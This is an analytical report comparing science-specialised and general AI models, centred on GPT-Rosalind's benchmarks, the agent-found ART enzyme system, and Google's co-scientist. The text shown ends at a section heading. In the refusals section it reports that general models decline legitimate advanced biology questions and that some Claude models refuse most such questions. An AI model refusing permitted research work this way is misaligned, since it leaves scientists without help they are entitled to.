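General models produced the 2026 proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of Navier–Stokes blowup. OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a model trained for the life sciences. Its June 2026 version started from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two models can show the effect of the extra training. However, biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, so the comparison depends heavily on how OpenAI measured the difference.

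### What OpenAI added to GPT-5.5

OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind in April. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research work such as finding papers and designing protocols. OpenAI and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics also tested it on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at writing new sequences. Using the best of ten attempts overstates how well a model typically performs. The test also didn't include a general model, so it provides little evidence of what the extra training achieved.

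OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version as "incrementally trained" from GPT-5.5, meaning that OpenAI continued training the finished general model on life-science data. Its abilities outside biology stayed about the same. OpenAI also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, which general models sometimes decline because the same knowledge could help someone cause harm. Either the life-science data or the training against refusals could raise a biology score.

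### How LifeSciBench works

OpenAI's main evidence comes from a benchmark it built, which Liu, Ho and colleagues describe in *LifeSciBench*. The benchmark has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. About half the tasks come with files, such as gel images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences. The model can search the internet but gives only one final response, which is graded against about 25 criteria written for that task.

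One task supplies gene-activity measurements from a slice of cervical tumour. The model has to sort the measured spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted drugs. Identifying the cell groups is worth 30 points, and the drug targets and treatment advice are worth 46. A response needs at least 70% of the 76 points to pass, so a model that gave perfect drug advice but got every cell group wrong would fail with 61%.

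In OpenAI's June scores, GPT-Rosalind leads clearly on some tests and very slightly on others. The last three rows are from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

| Test | Subject | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench, tasks passed | Research tasks across the life sciences | 36.1% | 25.7% |
| LifeSciBench, average score | The same tasks, with partial credit | 57.6% | 51.9% |
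| LabWorkBench | How changes to a lab protocol affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genomic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |

The LifeSciBench gain looks larger in pass rate than in average score, because a response that improves from 69% to 71% counts as an extra pass. The system card lists another pair of figures, 63.4% and 58.8%, labelled as pass rates but much closer to the average scores. A gain of about five points in average score is probably the fairest summary.

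Liu and colleagues found that GPT-Rosalind improved most at explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising evidence. On items that asked for an exact product, such as a DNA construct, it improved by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its pass rate rose by 15 points on tasks with text alone but by only six on tasks with files or web links. GPT-Rosalind had the highest average score of the five models tested on 386 tasks, but on the rest, almost half the benchmark, at least one general model matched or beat it.

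In a separate review, 453 experts who had not written LifeSciBench's tasks overwhelmingly judged them realistic. But OpenAI designed the benchmark, tested its own models on it and uses it to guide GPT-Rosalind's development, so the benchmark could favour that model even if nobody intended it. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) cautions that the scores don't measure effects on actual research, where scientists gather new evidence and change their plans.

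### How much fewer refusals could explain

The refusal rate of GPT-5.5 on these tasks would settle how much of the gain came from willingness to answer. The published scores at least allow a rough limit. Suppose GPT-5.5 scored zero whenever it refused, and would otherwise have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. For refusals to explain the whole rise in average score, it must have refused

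1 − 0.519/0.576 ≈ 10%

of the tasks, or about 74 of them. Answering those 74 would have raised its pass rate from 25.7% to about 28.5%, well short of 36.1%. Refusals could explain as much as eight of the ten extra points only in an extreme case, where GPT-5.5 would have narrowly passed every task it refused.

The pattern of gains also suggests that most of the improvement came from something other than fewer refusals. A cautious model seems more likely to refuse to write a DNA construct than to refuse to explain a clinical finding. Yet performance on construct tasks barely improved, while the pass rate on tasks connecting laboratory results to patients rose from 36.8% to 57.7%.

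Refusals matter much more for some other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leaves Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its life-science comparisons because they refuse most of the questions. Even a capable model can't help a biologist with questions it refuses, so answering them is a practical advantage of GPT-Rosalind, though not a scientific one.

### Vetted access

GPT-Rosalind still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For other advanced biology, OpenAI relies mainly on controlling who can use the model. In April, only US enterprise customers could apply for access. OpenAI opened applications to organisations worldwide in June and took the model out of research preview in September.

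An applicant must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and can restrict the model to approved staff on secure systems. OpenAI checks the identity of businesses, and government bodies working on biodefence or public health apply through a separate route. Approved organisations must give access only to people who need it and withdraw it when the need ends. OpenAI monitors use with automated classifiers and sometimes specialist review, and can restrict or revoke access.

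OpenAI's widely available models have automated monitors that block unsafe responses in real time, but OpenAI doesn't run these monitors for approved organisations. Someone at an approved organisation could therefore receive a harmful answer before anyone noticed, so the scheme depends heavily on how well customers control their own staff.

Only researchers at approved organisations can use GPT-Rosalind, but anyone can install OpenAI's related life-sciences plugin, which connects the company's general models to more than 50 databases and research tools.

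### Later general models

GPT-Rosalind's lead over general models probably lasted about five weeks. The system card came out on 3 June, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced a new general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July. Neither that announcement nor the later one for GPT-6 Astra includes GPT-Rosalind. The scores also can't be compared directly, because OpenAI seems to have changed the tests. GPT-5.5 scored 25.1% on MedChemBench in June and 35.5% in July. It is safer to compare how much each newer model improved on GPT-5.5 within the same set of results.

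| Subject | GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind, June | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, July |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | 51.9% to 57.6% | 50.4% to 59.9% |
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% to 27.5% | 35.5% to 48.3% |
| Genomics | 20.4% to 21.6% (GeneBench) | 12% to 28.7% (the harder GeneBench-Pro) |

The general model gained more in every row. Even GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper general model, scored 56% on LifeSciBench, improving on GPT-5.5 by almost as much as GPT-Rosalind did. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* provides some outside evidence of progress. Sol scored 68% on a test of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra then reached 60.3% on LifeSciBench, 49.3% on MedChemBench and 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro.

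OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench. This figure combines two results from the June comparison with GPT-5.5, in which GPT-Rosalind's accuracy was about 6% higher in relative terms (21.6% against 20.4%) and it used 31% fewer tokens. Most of the increase therefore comes from using fewer tokens rather than from greater accuracy, and the comparison doesn't include newer general models.

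The extra training may still be useful. OpenAI could repeat it on a newer general model, and it has promised eligible customers the latest versions. But a domain-trained model gets most of its ability from the general model it started from, and in this case one new generation of general model improved performance more than the specialist training did.

### Diminishing returns, a year later

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, from December 2025, gave reason to doubt that general models would keep improving at science. It found diminishing returns from scale and scores that varied widely across scientific tasks. The models it tested are now several generations old.

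Language models have since improved rapidly at genomics. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes 129 problems, each with a messy dataset that a program generated from a known biological cause. This makes the right answer certain, and it let the designers check that plausible but mistaken analyses fail. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly six times as many problems as GPT-5.2 while using about two-thirds as many tokens. At its lowest setting, it solved fewer than 10%, so longer reasoning still helped.

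Gains are still uneven across benchmarks, but the pessimism about progress has held up less well. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, 4.8 on GeneBench-Pro and 42.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, another science benchmark. LifeSciBench alone would suggest that progress had nearly stopped. These results show that the 2025 finding about scale was a poor guide to what the next year's models would achieve. The finding may still hold for scale itself, because newer models differ in their training as well as their size.

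### Tests by outside researchers

Researchers outside OpenAI have compared other specialised models with general ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question includes experimental evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and has one accepted answer. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science-specialised ones 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

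All four specialised models belong to one family, Intern-S, because few other specialised models can read images, so the result reflects that family more than specialisation in general. Intern-S2 Preview-397B got 29.0% and beat several general models. Han and colleagues work mostly at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the general ones, and they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in size and training. Refusals counted as wrong answers, which lowered the scores of some Claude models and slightly reduced the general average.

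The errors suggest that knowledge of a science may not be enough. The most common cause was imprecise reading of images, such as taking the wrong value from a curve. The second most common was relying on a familiar pattern instead of the evidence given. More training on scientific text would do little for the first problem and might worsen the second.

*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of specialisation and model size. The team, mostly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, tested models on written questions from the US astronomy olympiad. GPT-5 marked each answer as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0). The scores below are averages for the 204 questions without images. The number in a model's name is roughly its size in billions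 of parameters, except for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 0.708 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General | 0.654 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 0.333 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General | 0.328 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | General | 0.260 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 0.120 |
| AstroSage 8B | Astronomy | 0.101 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | Astronomy | 0.083 |

AstroSage 70B beat the general Llama model of the same size by 0.074, or about 15 more correct answers. The gap between AstroSage 70B and GPT-5.5 was about five times as large. At 8 billion parameters, the two astronomy models did slightly worse than Llama 3.

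Size doesn't fully explain that gap, because GPT-OSS 20B did about as well as AstroSage 70B with less than a third as many parameters. When Lama and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the same answers, GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.488 and AstroSage 70B scored 0.363. The newer general model's training seems to have mattered more than its size or its knowledge of astronomy. However, olympiad questions favour reasoning over specialist knowledge. Any of these models may also have seen some of the questions before, since the olympiad publishes its papers. AstroSage might do better at recalling details from research papers, which this test barely measured.

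### Why specialisation is hard to isolate

A controlled experiment would take two copies of one general model and train each further with the same amount of computation, one on data from a single science and the other on data of every kind. It would then test both with the same tools, the same time to reason and the same rules for refusing requests.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of specialisation. GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 share a starting point, but only GPT-Rosalind had the additional training, and its rules on refusing requests also changed. The Intern-S and AstroSage models differ from the leading general models in almost every respect. Outside researchers usually can't retrain the strongest commercial models, so they build on openly released ones, which are often smaller and older. A specialised model can therefore perform worse than a new general model even if specialisation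 improved it.

Lama and colleagues point out that the choice also depends on factors other than accuracy. For example, a laboratory can run an open model on its own computers and keep confidential data there.

### Small models on narrow tasks

The June 2026 survey *Reasoning4Sciences* is more favourable to specialised models and argues that small ones often outperform general ones on narrow tasks. This is compatible with the results above, because LifeSciBench and Science Edge Evaluation both cover many kinds of problem. A small model trained to predict one property of a molecule could fail nearly every question in them and still be the best tool for predicting that property.

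One test in OpenAI's system card supports part of this view, though the winner wasn't a language model. OpenAI asked its models to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. It compared the designs with those from Ledidi, a simple, free program that follows a gradient to raise a sequence's predicted score step by step. GPT-Rosalind scored 13.6%, far below the 80% win rate over Ledidi that OpenAI had set as the threshold for significant ability. GPT-5.5 scored 13.8%, so GPT-Rosalind's additional life-science training made no difference. OpenAI judged the designs with neural networks rather than laboratory experiments, which may have favored Ledidi because it optimizes a predicted score. Even so, a biologist with this task would do better with Ledidi than with either language model.

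## A new enzyme system found by general-purpose agents

OpenAI measured GPT-Rosalind on benchmarks whose answers experts already know, but research in biology starts without a known answer. In Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), agents running a general-purpose model searched DNA data and reported what seemed to be a previously undescribed enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists at the company then tested part of the system in a new laboratory and confirmed that an unusual stretch of the phages' DNA produces RNA, but they don't know what the system does.

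### Reverse transcriptases and CRISPR

Cells copy DNA into RNA, a related molecule that carries instructions or does other work in the cell. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that does the opposite, building DNA from RNA. HIV uses one to insert its genes into human cells, and laboratories use them to copy RNA into DNA, which is easier to study.

Bacteria often use reverse transcriptases to defend themselves against phages. For example, *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes a defence system called DRT10, in which a reverse transcriptase works with a partner RNA to make DNA that repeats the same sequence. Much of this enzyme family remains unstudied, so it was a reasonable place to look for something new.

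CRISPR is a different bacterial defence. A CRISPR array is a stretch of DNA in which a short sequence recurs at regular intervals. The repeats are separated by snippets that the cell or its ancestors took from invading viruses. The cell copies the array into RNA and cuts the RNA into short guides, each containing one snippet. A Cas protein carries a guide and cuts any DNA that matches it. Biologists turned this system into a gene-editing tool by designing their own guides.

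An array of repeats next to an enzyme interests biologists because it could store guides for that enzyme, though it could also be something else. Japanese researchers noticed CRISPR repeats in 1987, but it took until 2007 for an experiment to show that they protect bacteria from viruses, and gene editing followed in 2012.

### How the agents searched

Biologists usually search large DNA databases with a fixed series of programs that find relatives of a known protein and sort them by features the researchers chose in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such a search misses anything unusual that nobody thought to look for. Experts can spot oddities by reading the sequences, but there are far too many to read. The Anthropic team wanted to know whether a language model could do some of that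 reading.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how a team gave Claude one instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Agents running the Claude Mythos 5 model then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks.

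In bacteria, a reverse transcriptase often works with a protein and an RNA encoded by neighboring genes, so the agents looked for these partners as well as the enzymes. If the same gene appears beside the gene for the same kind of enzyme in many genomes, their products probably work together.

| Step | Result | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Find new reverse transcriptase systems | Staff scientists |
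| Collect the enzymes | About 200,000 clusters | Claude agents |
| Score possible partners | 3,564 protein families | Claude agents |
| Investigate the most promising | 19 reports | Claude agents |
| Review the reports | The repeat system goes forward | Staff scientists |
| Test the repeats | A set of distinct short RNAs | Staff scientists |

Anthropic's announcement reports about 3,500 candidates and 20 selected systems. The whole search took 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 tokens per session. OpenAI's agents used roughly 600 times as many on the Navier–Stokes equations.

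One agent found the system during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared the system with known ones and searched the literature before filing its report. Yoon and colleagues traced this pattern recognition to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That makes it less likely that the agent found the pattern some other way and only described it as noticing.

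A simple repeat-finding program could have detected the same array if someone had thought to run it there. The agent contributed by looking at that stretch of DNA and recognising that it was odd, even though its instructions didn't mention repeats.

### What the laboratory confirmed

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene of unknown function, and the array. Arrays contain 3 to 21 repeating units, each about 200 DNA letters long. None of the arrays has the Cas genes that accompany CRISPR.

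The laboratory tests showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin also reports, from data other researchers had already published, that in one phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array supplied up to 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes into an infection. The phage probably benefits from making so much of this RNA early in an infection, though that is only a hint about the RNA's purpose.

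Yoon and colleagues suggest that the different RNAs direct the enzyme, much as CRISPR guides direct a Cas protein. For this to be right, the enzyme must be active, it must use these RNAs, and what it does must depend on which RNA it uses. According to Constantin, the team had not yet shown even that the enzyme is active. The comparison with CRISPR therefore rests on the layout of the DNA and the existence of the RNAs. When Anthropic updated its post in late October, it still described the function as unknown.

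### General models joined to experts

Anthropic says Claude worked with only "high-level direction from our scientists", which seems accurate for the 21.5-hour search but less so for the project as a whole. Scientists who knew the field chose to search among reverse transcriptases, where an unknown system was likely to be found and would be valuable. They also chose the database, in which specialised software had already grouped billions of proteins by similarity. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, but they relied on biologists' databases and methods for comparing sequences.

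Anthropic also built the laboratory for this kind of work, and it had been running since the spring. The company says in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) that human scientists do all the experiments and that the laboratory doesn't handle pathogens that can infect people.

The model may not be purely general either. Anthropic says a single team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. Tu's tests, described earlier, suggest that the company's latest models were trained on large numbers of protein sequences. A language model might recognise a repeat without knowing any biology, because such models are good at spotting repeated text of any kind, but it would need some biology to know that a repeat beside a reverse transcriptase is worth reporting.

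ART is therefore best seen as the joint work of a general model and domain experts. The experts mattered most at the beginning and the end, while the agents did the reading in between. Anthropic ran its August campaign to design protein binders with little human involvement, but its *Claude accelerates protein design* predicts even stronger results if expert designers guide Claude and comment on its intermediate results.

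### Biologists' reactions and an earlier claim

Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the material. He called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery and thought the RNA repeats deserved further study, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026).

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the enzyme was already known and that the agents had flagged a pattern around it. It describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

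The history of CRISPR supports this objection, since twenty years passed between the first observation of the repeats and the decisive experiment. But an easy step can still hold up research if there are billions of sequences and few people to read them. The agents' search is useful if it reliably finds systems worth an experiment, and one example can't show how reliable it is. The other 18 reports would help show its reliability, especially if most of them led nowhere.

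Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, posed a more serious challenge when he said that his team had already found the pattern. He had worked on the system for four years, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had described it in unpublished doctoral work. His team had also discussed its research with Claude, and Mestre wondered whether Claude had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

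If Mestre's team saw the pattern first, ART was not new to science, but the agents could still have found it independently, since they could not have read an unpublished thesis in the literature. If the model had been trained on his conversations, the search would be much weaker evidence of what agents can find without help. The session records and internal signals show that the agent examined the DNA itself, which favours Anthropic's account, but they can't rule out that earlier training made the model more likely to pick out this enzyme. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data, and the same problem arose that month in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

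### Google's AI co-scientist

Google had tried a different design a year and a half earlier. Its AI co-scientist is a group of agents built on the general model Gemini 2.0 (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). It starts mainly from published papers, whereas Anthropic's agents started from raw DNA. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, then some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and others combine or improve the best ones.

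The system ranks its hypotheses in a tournament. Two hypotheses at a time compete in a simulated scientific debate, and the winner takes rating points from the loser under the Elo system used in chess. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should therefore win about 76% of their debates. But a language model judges the debates, so a high rating means that the model tends to pick that hypothesis over others, and only an experiment can show whether it is true.

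Google's partners tested hypotheses in three areas, including leukaemia and liver scarring. Some of the existing drugs the system proposed for leukaemia stopped cancer cells from growing in the laboratory, at doses patients could plausibly take. For liver scarring, Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tried drugs aimed at three suggested targets, and those aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue.

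The third test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by using parts of phages. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent about a decade learning how the same pieces reach different species. They found that the pieces build their own protein shells and attach tails from various phages, and each kind of tail fits different bacteria. Before publishing this, they asked the co-scientist the same question, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer.

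This was not an ideal held-out test, even though the experiment was complete and its result was still private. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which Penadés's team had already described these pieces of DNA taking tails from phages. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from phages of different species. Penadés thought it had done well to put the published parts together. But comparing the system's two days with the team's ten years is misleading, because much of the decade went into experiments whose results were available to the system.

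The liver result drew a similar criticism from Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, who told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. A laboratory test can confirm that a drug works, but not that the idea was new. By contrast, Anthropic's agents could not find the ART pattern in the published literature, but nobody has tested a hypothesis about its function.

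### The slow loop between hypothesis and experiment

An agent can use a proof checker to find out within minutes, and almost without error, whether its latest attempt works. A biology experiment takes far longer and, as Zitnik points out, gives only a partial answer.

ART shows why the answer is partial. An obvious next experiment is to purify the enzyme, mix it with one of the short RNAs and look for new DNA. If DNA appears, the enzyme can use that RNA in a test tube, but that doesn't establish what it does inside an infected cell. If none appears, the enzyme may be inactive, or it may need the partner protein, a different RNA or different salts. Lean's error messages identify the step that failed, but a failed experiment often has several possible explanations, and testing each one takes another experiment.

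Experiments can also produce wrong results. Suppose agents propose 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and a test detects 80% of the true ones but also passes 5% of the false ones. On average, it will pass 8 true hypotheses and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of those that pass will be false. Repeating the test on everything that passed would leave about 6.4 true hypotheses and 0.2 false ones. This removes nearly all the errors, but it takes more laboratory time and loses one or two true hypotheses. Repetition also corrects only random errors. If leukaemia cells in a dish respond differently from leukaemia in a patient, repeating the test in a dish will give the same misleading result.

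A single method's success rate can vary greatly between targets. In Anthropic's binder campaign, more than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from 0% for one target to as high as 90% for another. An agent that learned only from the easy targets would greatly overestimate its chances on the hard ones.

Faster searching therefore shortens a biology project less than it might seem to. Anthropic hopes that agents can reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. If finding a candidate takes two months and establishing its function takes three years, cutting the search to a day shortens the project from 38 months to about 36, or by around 5%. Agents could save more time by choosing better experiments so that scientists need to run fewer, but a search that ends with 19 reports doesn't test that ability.

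## What decides which route works, and what forecasts can draw from it

The eight cases suggest that which route works depends largely on whether the knowledge an answer requires exists in words and symbols or only in measurements, and on how easily someone can check the answer. Agents found both the ART enzyme system and a proof of Navier–Stokes blowup within days. Lean could check the proof almost at once, but biologists still don't know what ART does.

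### The eight cases compared

| Case | Data | Verifier and its speed | What experts supplied | Computation | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Sequences and measured atomic positions | Measured structures: seconds to compare, months or years to obtain | The archive, the alignments and the network's design | About 34,000 chip core-hours to train one AlphaFold 2 model | Bespoke models lead |
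| Hurricanes | Nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data | The weather: hours to days | Reanalysis, storm records and choice of tests | Under a minute on one chip for a 15-day forecast | A bespoke model leads, with no language model in the comparisons |
| Matrix multiplication | Symbols | A scoring program or Lean: usually minutes | A game for AlphaTensor, a scorer for AlphaEvolve, earlier theory for OpenAI's model | A week's training for AlphaTensor | A general model settled the exponent |
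| Olympiad problems | Text and Lean code | Lean, usually in minutes, or human markers | Training data and contest advice, in varying amounts | Up to three days per problem for AlphaProof | General models overtook AlphaProof |
| Fluid singularities | Equations | Residuals or Lean: minutes to hours | The forcing method and, for some proofs, months of guidance | 130 billion output tokens for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work | General models reached the proofs first |
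| Fermat and Riemann | Text and Lean code | Lean: usually minutes per step | Wiles's proof, Lean's library, a number theorist's guidance on Riemann | About six billion output tokens for Fermat | General models succeeded |
| GPT-Rosalind | Text, images and data files | Marking criteria: quick but approximate | Life-science training data and test tasks | Not published | The next general model improved more than the extra training had |
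| ART enzyme system | DNA letters | Laboratory experiments: slow and partial | The question, the database and all the experiments | 216 million tokens | A general model found a pattern of unknown function |

General models have advanced fastest in the four mathematical cases, where a language model can learn the theory from papers and test its attempts thousands of times. For protein structures and hurricanes, most of the useful knowledge is in large sets of measurements, and models built for those measurements still lead.

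The amount of computation doesn't separate the routes in the same way, because it varies widely within the general route. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that Claude used 31 million output tokens on its August result about the zeros of the zeta function. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, also a success of the general route, took about 4,000 times as many.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the point about checking, and its evidence doesn't depend on famous discoveries. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have deliberately trained their models. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had too little early data to rule one out. A program can score those problems too, so part of the speed-up on the other measures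 may come from what companies choose to train for.

Which route works depends more on the kind of question than on the subject of the research. Weather forecasting and the Navier–Stokes prize problem both concern the motion of fluids. General models proved a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, a task that requires a chain of arguments a person could write down. A hurricane forecast also depends on the present state of the whole atmosphere, which cannot be deduced by argument.

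### Cases that fit less easily

Which route works also depends on the record of past measurements. Easy checking alone is not enough, because hurricane forecasts are easy to check too, and general models have not done well at them.

General agents did badly at predicting protein structures unlike any already known, even though the question fits easily into text. A protein of 300 amino acids can be written as a string of 300 letters, but nobody has written down practical steps for getting from the letters to the shape, so a model has to learn the connection from measured structures. Whether the general route works therefore depends on whether the method, as well as the question, can be put into words or code. The same agents came close to AlphaFold 3 when they could look up a similar protein, because the database then supplied most of the missing knowledge.

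DNA data is a measurement too, but sequencing machines record it as letters, which a language model can read directly. That probably helped Claude notice the repeats in ART. Companies can also train general models on more of this kind of data, as Anthropic seems to have done with protein sequences. The boundary between the routes can therefore move without any change in the science.

Narrow programs can also do well on problems that suit general models. Examples are a simple rule-based solver for olympiad geometry and Ledidi, a free program for designing DNA sequences.

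Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers a wider range of sciences, reaches the related conclusion that the clearest breakthroughs tend to come in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. This fits the record of bespoke models, but it fits mathematics in late 2026 less well, because general models succeeded there with published theory and a proof checker and did not need a large archive of measurements.

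### Successes chosen after the fact

All eight cases are well known because something in them succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how often either route fails. The mathematical projects give some idea of the failure rate. AlphaProof Nexus solved about 2.5% of the Erdős problems it tried, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one of the open Millennium problems. Failed bespoke models are harder to count because teams have little reason to publish a network that never works.

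A rule that fits eight known results is also easy to find, particularly if it can be adjusted for awkward cases such as protein structure. Predictions made in advance would be a better test. The rule would be in doubt if a general model without specialist tools forecast hurricanes as well as DeepMind's network, or if a new bespoke system clearly beat general models at proving theorems. For now, the rule is more useful for guessing where the next successes will come than how many there will be.

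### How scientists use both

Working scientists mostly use general-purpose language models and specialised models for different jobs. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, used a common list of scientific tasks to sort 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Scientists used language models for general analysis, coding and preparing papers, and specialised models to make predictions within one field and to generate and classify data. The scientists surveyed used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants.

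The study calls the two kinds of model complements. In economics, two products are complements if making one cheaper raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. The small overlap in tasks shows only that the models rarely compete at present. Claude's work on proteins is better evidence that they are complements, since Claude relied on specialist models and has also made many such models faster. Google has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells both kinds. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Cloud to Offer Specialist AI Models for Science Research* (2026) describes Google's plan to offer SandboxAQ's models, which are trained on equations and laboratory data, for use alongside Gemini.

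Scientists in the survey said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that this share was highest in health and life sciences, where checking can mean a laboratory test. We would expect this pattern if the effort of checking limits what AI can do in a field.

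About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Both figures are based on the scientists' own estimates. Hall also notes that Google recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

A laboratory that can test only ten hypotheses a month gains little from a longer list unless it also gets better at choosing which ten to test. The study didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were. Codreanu thinks AI could help rank hypotheses by how practical, new and valuable they are. But about half of the scientists said AI had encouraged safer projects in their own work, and a ranking that favours easy tests could strengthen that tendency.

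### Scientists and simulators

In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Du gives a simple picture of how the two routes can work together. A language model, the "scientist", reads papers, proposes hypotheses and plans experiments. A specialised model, the "simulator", has learned from data how some part of the physical world behaves. The scientist can test many ideas on the simulator, send the best few to a laboratory and revise its ideas based on the results. Claude designed protein binders in roughly this way, with ESMFold2 as one of its simulators.

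Companies now sell tools built on this arrangement. Google's *Gemini for Science* introduces Science Skills, which connects general agents to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database of predicted structures. The agents Google is selling depend on specialised models for many of their answers, although Pulse 2.0's *Google Reveals Gemini For Science* quotes Google as saying that a new era of discovery will come from general agents rather than "narrow, specialized models".

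An agent can also build a simulator. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes Computational Discovery, a prototype, based partly on AlphaEvolve, that writes and scores thousands of variations of a program. With suitable data, such a system could produce a specialised scientific model and keep improving it, which would remove much of the engineering work from the domain-specific route. People would still need to collect the measurements, which Du treats as a separate task that needs physical laboratories and years of effort.

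Du argues that reasoning is enough in a field with strong theory, while other fields need simulators because they have to learn from data. Weather is a difficult case for this view because its theory is excellent, yet learned models have overtaken the simulations based on it. But Du points out that physics-based modelling supplied the training data, so the theory still mattered.

In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. This is easy to imagine for data analysis, but many experiments with living cells or animals take far longer than a night, no matter how well an agent plans them.

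### What a time horizon measures

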